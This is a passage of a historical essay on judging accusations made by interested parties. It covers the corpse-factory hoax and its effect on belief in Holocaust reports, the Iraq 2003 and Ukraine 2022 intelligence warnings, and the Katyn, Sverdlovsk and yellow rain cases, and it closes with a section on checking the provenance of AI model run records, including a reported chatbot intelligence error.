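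In public, the government neither denied the corpse factory story nor invented evidence for it. On 30 April 1917 a minister told the House of Commons that he had no information beyond the extract from the German press. Soon afterwards British troops captured a German army order about delivering bodies to the plants. According to Hansard (1925), the war secretary later explained that the War Office had allowed the order to be published because it seemed to corroborate the story when taken together with the newspaper articles and existing rumours. But the order and the correspondent's article supported the story only if *Kadaver* meant human bodies, so mistranslating that one word would undermine both. The Evening Post's *The Corpse Factories* (1925) reported that Charles Masterman, the wartime head of propaganda, said in 1925 that he had examined the story and found that the word applied only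 to horses.

The story was discredited in the autumn of 1925. Brigadier-General John Charteris, a Conservative MP who had headed intelligence for the British army in France, spoke about it on a visit to New York. According to the Manawatu Herald's *Famous War Tale* (1925), he said he had taken the caption from a photograph of dead horses, put it on a photograph of dead German soldiers and sent the result to Chinese newspapers. Neander writes that Charteris denied this when he got home.

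On 2 December the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that the German chancellor had authorised him to say the story had never had any foundation. The Evening Star's *Corpse Factory* (1925) reports that Chamberlain accepted the denial and trusted that nobody would revive the false report. Neander calls this a formal apology, but in the newspaper's short account Chamberlain does not say that any British official had done wrong. Not everyone was persuaded that the story was false. That October, a General Campbell had told the press that he had visited a tunnel at St Quentin and seen vats in which he was convinced the Germans had been refining bodies.

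Historians still disagree about how much of this was planned. Clarke (2017), in *100 years of Fake News*, notes that the Labour politician Arthur Ponsonby blamed the government and its friends in the press, while others have blamed newspapers owned by Lord Northcliffe. Adrian Gregory, whom Neander quotes, thinks that most atrocity stories began as rumours among the public and that newspapers picked them up. Neander prefers a feedback loop, in which an editor prints a rumour, readers believe it because it is in print, and their letters give him more to print. Whichever view is right, the government's fault was much the same, since it had reason to doubt the story by 1917 and waited eight years to say so.

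### How the killings came to look like inventions

In 1928 Ponsonby published *Falsehood in War-Time*, which its subtitle called an assortment of lies that had circulated during the First World War. The book went through five impressions in ten months. In Time magazine, *Ponsonby's Report* presented his examples to American readers as "proofs", beginning with the story of the severed hands. On that story, Ponsonby had quoted a former Italian prime minister, who wrote that the Allies, including the Italian government, had spread absurd inventions to rouse their people.

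Ponsonby was right about the hands and the corpse factory, but some readers drew the wrong conclusion from such examples. *The Great Lie*, a 1930 socialist article about his book, asks who still believes in the corpse factory, then moves on to "atrocities that never happened", faked photographs and doctored documents, and calls all of it lies. A few proven inventions had become a reason to reject a whole class of reports, some of which described real massacres. Readers should have considered each accusation somewhat less likely, because the exposures showed that Allied officials and newspapers were less careful than people had thought. But an English newspaper's mistranslation of a German word did not make German diaries less reliable.

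The exposures also had government support. Neander describes a War Guilt Department in the German Foreign Office that promoted books denying or minimising German crimes, hoping to undermine the case for the reparations Germany had to pay under the peace treaty. Pöhlmann (2017) writes that governments steered and paid for most of the research on the 1914 killings between the wars. A reader in 1930 would have had trouble finding a disinterested account of what had happened at Dinant.

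Many soldiers had stopped believing the newspapers long before Charteris spoke in New York. In *Disenchantment* (1922), the journalist C. E. Montague, who served in France, remembers a censor cutting the word "good" from a report that British troops had sat on a captured trench "smoking good German cigars". Montague considers the corpse-factory story the boldest example of this kind of reporting. According to Neander, "can't believe a word you read" had become a catchphrase in the army. The official disavowal of 1925 confirmed a suspicion that millions of men had brought home, which may be why it made such an impression.

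### Reports of the Holocaust

On 8 August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress representative in Geneva, asked the American and British consulates there to forward a message. An informant with high German connections had reported a plan to kill between 3.5 and 4 million Jews, possibly with prussic acid. Riegner added that he could not confirm it. By then the Germans had already killed more than a million Jews in Poland and the Soviet Union.

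Riegner wanted the State Department to pass the message to Stephen Wise, a New York rabbi who led the American Jewish Congress. Elbridge Durbrow, an official in the department's European division, advised against it, calling the allegation fantastic and saying the United States could do nothing to help if it was true. Wise learned of the message at the end of August from a British MP. Sumner Welles, the under-secretary of state, asked him to keep quiet while the department looked for confirmation. This took until 24 November, when Wise announced the news to the press with the department's agreement.

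Other reports that had arrived in the meantime helped the case less than they should have. On 2 September the Polish embassy in Washington received a telegram from Recha Sternbuch, who represented an Orthodox Jewish rescue organisation in Switzerland. She wrote that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from Warsaw and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The mass murder was real, but the story about a soap factory was false, and anyone who remembered 1917 would recognise it. Neander found that Paul Squire, the American consul in Geneva, wrote in a memorandum that month that reports from Poland included stories "obviously left over from the horror tales of the last war". Wise repeated the claim about soap at his press conference and said that the State Department vouched for it.

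Rumours about what the Germans did with bodies were bound to spread around places where thousands of people had disappeared. So although the claim about soap was a reason to doubt that Sternbuch's informants had seen inside a factory, it was a poor reason to doubt that the people from Warsaw were dead.

By the end of the year, governments had more than rumours. The Jewish Virtual Library recounts that Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, reached London in November and told Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, about the murder of Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and at the Belzec camp. On 17 December the Allied governments jointly condemned the extermination of the Jews. An eyewitness account in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The "Final Solution"* describes the House of Commons standing in silence at the news. In July 1944 the Foreign Office (1944)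 still referred to this declaration in a telegram to Moscow. In their official statements, the Allies treated the reports as true.

In private, people were less sure of the reports. In the summer of 1943 Karski went to Washington and met Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish Supreme Court justice. By Karski's later account, Frankfurter listened and said that he was unable to believe it. When the Polish ambassador protested that Karski was telling the truth, Frankfurter answered that he had not called Karski a liar, only said that he could not believe him.

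That August the British and American governments were drafting a statement on German crimes in Poland, and the draft mentioned gas chambers. Cavendish-Bentinck objected. In a minute of 27 August, which Neander quotes, he wrote that the reports reminded him of the stories about using corpses to make fat, "which was a grotesque lie". He added that this lie had led people to dismiss true stories of German crimes as propaganda, and that Britain would weaken its case by endorsing stories without evidence. In the same minute he accepted that the Germans were out to destroy all Jews who were unfit for work. The two governments removed the reference to gas chambers.

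Cavendish-Bentinck knew the corpse factory story had damaged public trust, and he was trying not to repeat the mistake. His policy would have been good if the gas chambers had been another invention. But he treated the resemblance between the two stories as evidence against the second, instead of asking how their sources differed. Several witnesses and organisations had by then described killing by gas, whereas the 1917 story had depended on rumours and the translation of one word.

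### Majdanek and the opinion polls

The Red Army captured the Majdanek camp, outside the Polish city of Lublin, in July 1944, before the Germans could destroy the gas chambers. A month later the Soviet authorities took Western correspondents to see it. The correspondents could inspect the physical evidence themselves, but the officials showing it to them were a contested source. That January, Soviet officials had shown a similar group the mass graves at Katyn and blamed the Germans for murders that Soviet police had committed.

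Some journalists believed what they saw. W. H. Lawrence of the *New York Times*, who had doubted earlier atrocity stories, wrote that Majdanek had convinced him. The BBC refused to use Alexander Werth's report because, he later wrote, it suspected a Russian propaganda stunt. On 13 September *The Christian Century*, an American Protestant magazine, called the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked" (quoted in Neander).

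The Soviet account did contain a large error. The correspondents heard that as many as 1.5 million people had died at Majdanek, and the museum at the camp now estimates about 78,000. Sceptics were right to doubt the number, but it was badly wrong to conclude from it that the camp was a stunt, because the gas chambers, the ovens and the warehouse of victims' shoes were real.

In January 1943 Gallup told Americans that Germans were said to have killed two million Jews since the war began, and asked whether they thought this was true or just a rumour. Slightly under half thought it was true, more than a quarter called it a rumour, and the rest had no opinion. The poll came only a few weeks after the Allied declaration, so respondents who called it a rumour were disbelieving their own government.

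By November 1944 most Americans accepted that mass murder was taking place, but they underestimated the number of victims (Gallup, 1944, *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true*). According to *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* (Greene and Newport, 2018), 36 per cent of respondents thought that the Germans had murdered 100,000 people or fewer in concentration camps, and slightly less than a quarter thought the figure was above a million. By then the Germans and their collaborators had killed well over 5 million Jews.

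The two polls cannot be compared directly. The 1943 question named the Jews and gave a figure, while the 1944 question was about murders in concentration camps and let people give their own estimate. Someone who answered "true" in 1944 might have been thinking of a few thousand prisoners. Still, the later poll shows that many people who no longer doubted the killings could not imagine their extent.

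### Was the memory of propaganda the cause?

Walter Laqueur's *The Terrible Secret* (1980) and Deborah Lipstadt's *Beyond Belief* (1986) both treat the memory of the First World War as one reason for the disbelief. Laqueur writes that "no one wanted to be misled for the second time within one generation". Lipstadt found that American newspapers had printed much of the news about the murders, but often in short items on inside pages, where readers might miss it or suppose that the editors did not quite believe it.

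Neander goes further and says there can be no doubt that the soap stories undermined the reports from Poland and delayed action that might have saved many lives. Documents from the time support the first half of this claim well. Squire in 1942, Cavendish-Bentinck in 1943 and *The Christian Century* in 1944 each brought up the First World War unprompted, and the last two specifically mentioned its corpse stories. These remarks are better evidence than explanations given years later would be, because by then the propaganda of 1917 would have made a convenient excuse.

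The second half is much harder to support, because it requires showing that these people or their governments would have acted differently if they had never heard of the corpse factory. Other documents show people doubting the reports for other reasons. Roger Allen, a Foreign Office official who worked with Cavendish-Bentinck, wrote in August 1943 that he could never understand the advantage of a gas chamber over a machine gun or starvation. He was judging the report by whether the method made sense to him. Frankfurter's reaction also had little to do with sources, since he thought Karski was honest. Laqueur describes Jewish communities in occupied Europe that heard about the killings and did not believe in them either, though they had far more reason than an American editor to take the danger seriously. The crime had no precedent, and this alone could make people doubt it.

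Prejudice affected how officials treated the witnesses. Cavendish-Bentinck wrote in his minute that Poles, and Jews to a far greater extent, tended to exaggerate German atrocities to stir up the British. Jewish organisations had an interest in being believed, but they also had the contacts in Poland. Discounting all Jewish sources left very few people who could have told London what was happening there.

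Polls from before the murders began also show prejudice. Greene and Newport report that in April 1938, 54 per cent of Americans said the persecution of Europe's Jews was partly the Jews' own fault, and another 11 per cent said it was entirely their fault. That November, 94 per cent disapproved of the Nazi treatment of Jews, yet 72 per cent opposed letting more Jewish exiles into the country. Those respondents believed that the persecution was happening, so disbelief cannot explain their opposition. Greene and Newport attribute much of the opposition to unemployment and a wish to stay out of European affairs.

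Official policy also contributed to inaction, separately from disbelief. Durbrow's second reason for holding back Riegner's message, that nothing could be done, would have applied even if he had believed it. In February 1943 the State Department told its legation in Switzerland to stop forwarding such reports for private individuals. Officials who merely thought the reports false could have kept collecting them. By April 1944, according to another essay at History News Network, 70 per cent of Americans supported giving temporary refuge to victims of Nazi persecution. The government brought in 982 refugees under the scheme that followed.

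Editors were cautious partly for ordinary professional reasons. No Western reporter could go to occupied Poland, the reports came through exile governments and Jewish organisations, and the figures varied from one report to the next. Even an editor who had never heard the corpse factory story might have put such reports on page ten.

The earlier propaganda therefore made the later reports harder to believe, but probably by less than Neander claims. It gave cautious people a known hoax to compare them with, and it did most harm to the claims that resembled the old story, those about the disposal of bodies and, by association, the gas chambers. It explains less of the failure to admit refugees, which began before the reports and continued after most of the public believed them. A stronger test would compare Americans who were adults in 1917 with those too young to remember it. If memory of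 the hoax was the main cause of disbelief, the older group should have been clearly more sceptical in January 1943.

### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He showed satellite photographs and played recordings of intercepted conversations. The United States and Britain invaded the following month. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, reported that it had found no stockpiles. Powell's description of mobile biological laboratories had come largely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

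The same two governments began warning in late 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early December the *Washington Post* published details of an American intelligence assessment that Russia could attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops, along with satellite photographs of the forces near the border. On 22 January 2022 the British Foreign Office announced, without publishing evidence, that Moscow was looking for a pro-Russian leader to install in Kyiv and was considering a former Ukrainian MP, Yevhen Murayev.

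On 3 February the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invading. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked him for the evidence. Price replied that he had just given it, meaning his own statement, which the government had declassified. Lee said this was not evidence and that he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Price gave no further evidence, saying the government had to protect its sources and methods.

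Powell's successor Antony Blinken acknowledged at the Security Council on 17 February that some people doubted the warnings because earlier intelligence had been wrong. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. He then said he expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, launch missile strikes and cyberattacks, and advance on Kyiv, but he did not say how he knew.

There were reasons for doubt besides Iraq, just as there had been reasons besides the corpse factory in 1942. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right about the attack. French intelligence had judged that conquering Ukraine was not in Russia's interest, because it would have a monstrous cost and Russia had other options. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had a motive to play down the warnings, which he complained in late January were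 spreading panic and hurting the economy.

Someone deciding how much the record of 2003 should count against the warnings could have judged the build-up and the predicted invasion separately. Commercial satellite companies were selling photographs of the Russian camps, and people in Russia and Belarus were posting videos of tanks on trains, so nobody had to take a government's word for the build-up. The American prediction of an invasion had a short deadline, so inventing it would soon have embarrassed the officials who made it. In 2003, by contrast, Powell had described hidden weapons that nobody outside Iraq could easily look for, in support of a war his government wanted to fight.

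Lee was right that he had only governments' word for what Russia intended to do with its troops, because a government with intercepted messages or an informant in Moscow could not show him that evidence without risking the source. Russia invaded on 24 February, which confirmed the main warning. The invasion did not establish whether Moscow had planned the film or chosen Murayev, and the American and British governments kept their evidence for those claims secret.

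## Three accusations from an adversary and what settled them

An accusation that depends on secret files, like the American claims about the staged film and Murayev, may stay unresolved for decades. But three twentieth-century accusations between enemies were eventually settled fairly clearly. In 1943 Nazi Germany announced that the Soviet Union had murdered thousands of captured Polish officers, which was true. In 1980 the United States said that anthrax deaths in a Soviet city came from a military laboratory, which was also true. From 1981 the United States accused Soviet allies in South-East Asia of spraying villages with toxins, but this almost certainly never happened.

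### Katyn

After the Red Army invaded eastern Poland in September 1939, the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, held about 15,000 Polish officers, policemen and professional men in three camps. The guards emptied the camps in April and May 1940. The NKVD moved about 400 of the men to another camp, and none of the others wrote home or reappeared after that. On 13 April 1943 the German forces occupying the Smolensk region announced that they had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, and that the Soviets had shot them.

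In *Stalin's Killing Field*, Fischer writes that the German propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, hoped the news would split the alliance against Germany. Goebbels also wanted to present the murders as a Jewish-Bolshevik conspiracy, although 700 to 900 of the victims were themselves Polish Jews. He deserved very little trust as an accuser, and German troops had held the area since July 1941, long enough to have committed the murders themselves. The dispute therefore depended on when the men died. If they died in the spring of 1940, the Germans could not have shot them, because the Soviets controlled the forest then.

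The Germans invited a medical commission from 12 European universities and neutral countries to examine the bodies. On 30 April it signed a statement that the men had died in the spring of 1940. Polish doctors, priests and Red Cross workers also visited the graves, but all of them depended on the Germans for access. When the Polish government in exile asked the International Red Cross to investigate, Stalin broke off relations with that government. His refusal of a neutral inquiry was weak evidence of guilt, though it looked bad, because even Churchill thought no fair inquiry was possible on ground the Nazis controlled.

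Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the exiled Poles, set out the evidence in a despatch to the Foreign Office on 24 May. He wrote that evidence from the graves would normally be "highly suspect", because the Germans had supervised the inspections, and he gave at least as much attention to evidence from elsewhere. Families in Poland had received many letters from the three camps until the end of March 1940, but after that they heard only from the 400 survivors. Anyone who thought the prisoners were still alive when the Germans came had to explain why thousands of them had sent no letters for more than a year.

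Soviet officials had also given the Poles a series of incompatible answers. Before the German announcement, they said they had released the officers, that the men were perhaps in Germany, or that they had no information. Three days after it, they suggested that the Germans had dug up skeletons from an archaeological site. Ten days later the foreign minister, Molotov, said the Germans had captured the Poles in July 1941 and murdered them then. A later statement dated the murders to shortly before the announcement. If the Germans really had captured thousands of prisoners in 1941, Soviet officials could have said so when the Poles enquired, but they did not until the graves were open.

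O'Malley also mentioned the young conifers on the graves, which he thought the executioners had planted in the spring of 1940. His weakest argument was that the German army rarely murdered prisoners of war, when it had already shot or starved Soviet prisoners in enormous numbers. But the case did not depend on this point. O'Malley concluded, with some hesitation, that the Soviets had probably killed the officers.

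The British government kept O'Malley's report secret because it needed the Red Army. Even before O'Malley wrote it, Churchill had told his foreign secretary that there was no use "prowling morbidly" round the graves, as *Germans find bodies at Katyn* recounts. O'Malley acknowledged that Britain had discouraged the press and public from trying to "probe the ugly story to the bottom", according to the International Churchill Society. Churchill sent the report to Roosevelt, but the public could not read it in print until a Polish foundation in London published it in 1972.

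American officials behaved similarly. In 1944 Roosevelt's envoy George Earle concluded that the Soviets were guilty, and the president ordered him not to publish. The Germans had taken John Van Vliet, an American prisoner of war, to see the graves, and he reached the same conclusion. When he reported it in Washington in 1945, the head of army intelligence marked his report "Top Secret" and swore him to silence, and the report then disappeared, as TIME describes.

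The Soviets held their own inquiry after the Red Army retook Smolensk in the autumn of 1943. The NKVD destroyed a Polish Red Cross cemetery and removed other evidence. In January 1944 a commission of Soviet citizens under a surgeon named Burdenko blamed the Germans and dated the murders to 1941. Three American journalists and the American ambassador's daughter, Kathleen Harriman, came to see the exhibits and endorsed this finding. Fischer says the Soviets had planted the exhibits, and Harriman later withdrew her endorsement. At the Nuremberg trials in 1946, the judges heard witnesses from both sides but announced no decision on who was guilty.

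The House Select Committee on the Katyn Forest Massacre (1952) was less neutral than it claimed when it called itself the first neutral committee to investigate the case. American troops were fighting communist forces in Korea at the time, and the committee wrote that Katyn might have been "a blueprint for Korea". But it collected a lot of evidence that the Germans had never handled. Its 81 witnesses included 26 Polish officers who had been in the camps. One described NKVD guards with fixed bayonets moving prisoners from a train near Katyn straight into a bus with smeared windows, which drove off and came back for more about half an hour later. The committee also invited the Soviet government to take part. The Soviets refused but sent a copy of Burdenko's report, which the committee put in the record.

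The committee unanimously found the NKVD guilty. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the committee also said in its final report that Roosevelt's administration had kept the crime from the public out of military necessity. The evidence that the crime took place in 1940 was already strong in 1943, so Washington's position changed between then and 1952 more because of its changed relations with Moscow than because of new evidence.

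Another kind of evidence came from photographs that German reconnaissance aircraft took between 1941 and 1944, which the CIA analyst Robert Poirier studied in 1981. They showed that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans arrived but not during the occupation, and that bulldozers were at the graves after the Soviets returned. The earliest pictures were especially valuable because the pilots took them before anyone had a reason to fake evidence about Katyn.

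In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev gave the Polish president documents that left no doubt of Soviet guilt, but he blamed only Stalin's police chief and the chief's deputy. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin released the order itself, which Stalin and other Politburo members had signed on 5 March 1940. It condemned 21,857 people. According to Gregory, 4,421 of them were shot at Katyn, and the rest came from other camps and prisons.

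O'Malley reached the right answer in about six weeks, helped by letters and diplomatic notes that the Germans could not have forged, but the official admission took 47 years.

### Sverdlovsk

Early in 1980, Western newspapers reported that anthrax had broken out the previous spring in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American agencies said the victims had inhaled spores from a military microbiology facility there. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so the United States stood to gain a propaganda victory and an argument against trusting Moscow on arms control. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals.

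The meat explanation was reasonable. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, and it had been present in the region since before 1917. Sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. City officials had put up posters about uninspected meat and burned such meat at road checkpoints, as they would have if meat were the cause. Some American rumours also greatly overstated the number of deaths. A summary from the Office of Justice Programs mentions accounts of 30 to 40 deaths a day, but the best list of victims contains 68 names in all.

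In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and answered specialists' questions. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) write in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended found the account plausible but wanted more evidence about the patients and the autopsies. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking since 1986 for permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk, and he got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

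The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together the cases from a list of 68 dead whose families the Russian government was compensating, the names on the graves, and notes from 42 autopsies. Russian pathologists had already used their autopsies to show that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. This was strong evidence against the meat story, but it did not show where the spores had come from.

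To find out, the team visited the families and asked where each patient had been in the first week of April 1979. They established both a home and a workplace for 66 patients. They mapped most people with daytime jobs at their workplaces and pensioners at home, and 57 of the 66 fell in a strip about 4 kilometres long that ran south from the military facility, Compound 19, to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Tainted meat should have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, so there was no reason for the cases to follow a narrow line through workplaces.

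Some of the apparent exceptions helped to date the release. Nine patients lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but five had been attending military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes met during the day and began on Monday 2 April, which one family confirmed from a diary. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. If a single cloud of spores had infected everyone, it must have passed between those dates.

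The team then obtained the city airport's weather records from an archive in Colorado. Within that period, the wind blew along the line of cases only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Winds from that direction made up less than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month, so the match was unlikely to be chance. Livestock had also died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the compound, and the earliest confirmed deaths were on 5 April. The same cloud probably infected the sick animals that Moscow blamed for the outbreak.

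A Russian official objected that a leak at the compound should have caused many more cases nearby than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud spreads sideways as it thins. They calculated that the dose along the centre of the plume fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4. The cloud could therefore infect a similar number of people over a wider area.

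After the study, nobody could explain why the disease killed no one under 24, and estimates of the amount released ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. The map also could not show what the facility was doing with anthrax. Medical Xpress (2016) attributes the leak to a faulty filter at a spore production plant, drawing partly on the account of Ken Alibek, a former Soviet scientist. In 1992 a newspaper quoted Yeltsin, who ran the region for the Communist Party in 1979, as saying that the KGB admitted military work was the cause. The admission went against Russia's interest, but it reached the public second-hand and without details. The map and the wind records confirmed the admission about 14 years after the accusation.

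### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said in West Berlin that his government had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia. His department's reports eventually listed about 400 attacks by Soviet-backed forces between 1975 and 1982, mostly in Laos and Cambodia. If the charge was true, Moscow had broken two treaties. Haig's staff saw the charge's political value. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) quotes a memorandum that advised him to keep the finding from the press for the moment, "in order not to preempt our strategy for securing the maximum impact".

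Much of the evidence came from refugees from the Hmong, a highland people of Laos who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. Many said that aircraft had sprayed a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people vomit, bleed and die. They gave investigators leaves and bark with small yellow spots. Samples also went to a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which reported trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. When Haig spoke, the laboratory evidence consisted of one unconfirmed analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Army intelligence staff had thought it unwise to publish the result before anyone had repeated it.

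No other laboratory convincingly repeated the finding. The Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million of one toxin, in a yellow powder from Laos. The US Army's chemical laboratory and its British counterpart at Porton Down each tested portions of the same powder and found no trichothecenes, although their methods could detect a few parts per million. In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) report that the army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found the toxins in none. Laboratories in Britain, France and Sweden found none in their samples either. A laboratory at Rutgers University had reported trichothecenes in another yellow sample, but that sample also proved to be mostly pollen.

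The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces on its equipment may have contaminated the samples. The blood tests were also a problem because most of the refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks. In an army experiment on monkeys, a breakdown product of the toxin was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours.

Reports by Haig and his successor said that people who had not been attacked tested negative, but a later army intelligence report listed 24 positives among 146 such people, or 16 per cent. The Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 samples from alleged victims. On these figures, a positive result was only about two and a half times as common among alleged victims, though the comparison is rough because the samples came from different periods. British scientists also found trichothecenes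 in Thai crops, although Haig had said that the toxins did not occur naturally in the region. Canadian investigators found them in the blood of five people in Thailand who had been nowhere near an alleged attack.

The yellow spots were bee faeces. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. At least 100 other samples gave the same result. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to the poison so that people would inhale it, and one called this a "very clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia and that no two spots contained the same mix, even on a single leaf. A Soviet factory was unlikely to have produced that variety. Tests of one sample also showed that something had digested the contents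 of the pollen grains and left the shells, as bees do.

It was still unclear whether bees could produce anything people would mistake for rain. In March 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, went to Thailand with a Thai colleague and got caught in a shower of bee faeces. According to a newspaper account, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, it lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots on every square metre. The bees were flying so high that people could barely see them. In 1976 Chinese scientists had investigated similar showers in Jiangsu province, where some villagers also believed aircraft were dropping poison, and had concluded that the showers were bee faeces.

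This made the witnesses' accounts of a yellow poison much weaker, though it did not prove that every witness was wrong. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments began to check the testimony in 1983. Earlier interviewers had asked leading questions and had selected people who said they had seen attacks. One man who had described an attack "with his own eyes" told the new team that others had told him about it. Three families who had lived ten metres apart gave dates for the same attack that differed by more than four months. A resistance leader who had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks supposedly took place said he had never seen one.

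Schwartzstein, a defender of the charge, pointed out in The Harvard Crimson's *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?* (1983) that bees do not make trichothecenes. Bee faeces alone therefore cannot account for the positive tests, but laboratory contamination or mould on the samples could. Defenders have also argued that the toxins decayed before other laboratories tested for them. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment has shown them breaking down under the storage conditions.

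A 1987 newspaper piece, *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting*, claims that the attacks gradually stopped after the press publicised them. If so, the team that arrived in 1983 came too late. This is possible, and no later investigation could completely rule out an attack in 1979. But the team's late arrival would not explain why the samples people had collected earlier were bee faeces, or why nobody recovered a chemical shell or rocket from hundreds of alleged attacks. A retired CIA officer recalled that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese prisoners and defectors he and his colleagues questioned knew anything about such weapons.

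The newspaper piece also attacks Meselson's motives, calling him an intellectual father of the treaty that the Soviets had allegedly broken. He and his co-authors were parties to the dispute, and most detailed accounts of it are theirs. But their case relies heavily on results from the American army and its allies, whose governments would have gained by confirming the accusation. The British government said in June 1982 that it believed chemical weapons had been used, but it did not publish Porton Down's negative results until 1986. By 1987, six years after Haig's speech, the public evidence for toxin warfare had largely collapsed. The Reagan administration still repeated the charge in its report to Congress that year and did not withdraw it later.

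### Why the two Cold War charges ended differently

The United States made both the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk charges against the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, with much the same motive and intelligence services. Someone who discounted the charges because of American interests and the American record would have discounted both about equally. Someone who judged by the amount of evidence would probably have believed the wrong one. In 1982 the evidence for yellow rain included witnesses, physical samples, positive laboratory tests and reports of hundreds of attacks. For Sverdlovsk, the public had press reports and an American assertion, which the Soviet Union disputed with a detailed explanation.

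The American and Soviet governments agreed that anthrax had killed people in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, but disagreed about whether it had spread through the air or in contaminated meat. Spores released into the air from the military compound should have infected people who were downwind that day and left signs of disease in their lungs. Contaminated meat should have infected the people who ate it, wherever they lived, and caused mainly intestinal illness. Investigators could test these predictions without assuming that either government was honest. With yellow rain, even the existence of the attacks was disputed. The symptoms could also have come from malaria, dysentery, smoke or the blast of ordinary shells, so a refugee's illness was weak evidence of poison.

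The best Sverdlovsk records were made for reasons unrelated to the accusation. An airport had recorded its wind, a reservist's family had kept a diary, and Soviet vets had written down which sheep died in a village 50 kilometres away. None of them could have known that their records would later fit together. Much of the yellow rain evidence, in contrast, came from interviews and samples that investigators collected because they were looking for chemical warfare. Frightened people who are asked for signs of poison will probably hand over any unfamiliar substance they have found.

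New evidence also affected the charges differently. In Sverdlovsk, the autopsies, the map, the weather records and the animal deaths all pointed to an airborne release, and an error in one would not have caused an error in the others. With yellow rain, better tests discredited evidence that had seemed solid. When the pollen turned up, officials kept their theory by adding an unlikely assumption about how the Soviets made the weapon. Theories sometimes need revision, but the only support for this assumption was the theory it was meant to save. Moscow's changing stories about Katyn had the same weakness.

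How long each case took to settle depended more on access to evidence than on whether the accusation was true. Refugees had carried the yellow samples out of Laos, so laboratories in several countries could examine them while the Soviet Union still existed. The Sverdlovsk graves, families and pathologists were inside the accused country, and outsiders could not reach them until 1992. By 1990 the anthrax charge had gone unconfirmed for ten years, but this was little reason to doubt it, because nobody had yet had a proper chance to check it.

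The collapse of the yellow rain charge could easily have misled people about Sverdlovsk. Robinson and colleagues published their criticism in the autumn of 1987, and the Soviet doctors arrived with their account of tainted meat the following spring. The evidence that yellow rain in Laos was bee faeces had no bearing on what people in Sverdlovsk had inhaled, though by then it was reasonable to trust American claims about Soviet biological weapons somewhat less. Meselson had done much to discredit the yellow rain charge and had found the Soviet explanation for Sverdlovsk plausible. He later went to Sverdlovsk and confirmed that the Americans had been right about it.

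## Checking that a record is genuine, complete and from the model named

The wind records that helped settle the Sverdlovsk dispute were convincing because an airport had made them for its own purposes. With an AI model's run, the accuser has often made the record, stored it and chosen which parts to publish. Before interpreting such a record, a reader needs to know where it came from, who else has a copy, and whether anyone could have changed or shortened it.

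### Finding where a claim began

On 20 September 2026 the *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, reported that false intelligence written with AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) attributes the facts about the ship to CNN, so a reader who distrusts Chinese state media can judge CNN's reporting instead. The newspaper's interest may explain why it ran the story and why it sought comment from a Shanghai academic, who saw the incident as evidence that the two countries urgently need to cooperate.

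CNN's report of 18 September relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst in an American special operations command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not find out what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

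CNN has little reason to help Beijing, and four sources are better than one, but readers cannot tell whether the four learned of the incident separately or all heard the same account. Readers also have no trace to examine, so they are relying on CNN's judgement of people they cannot question.

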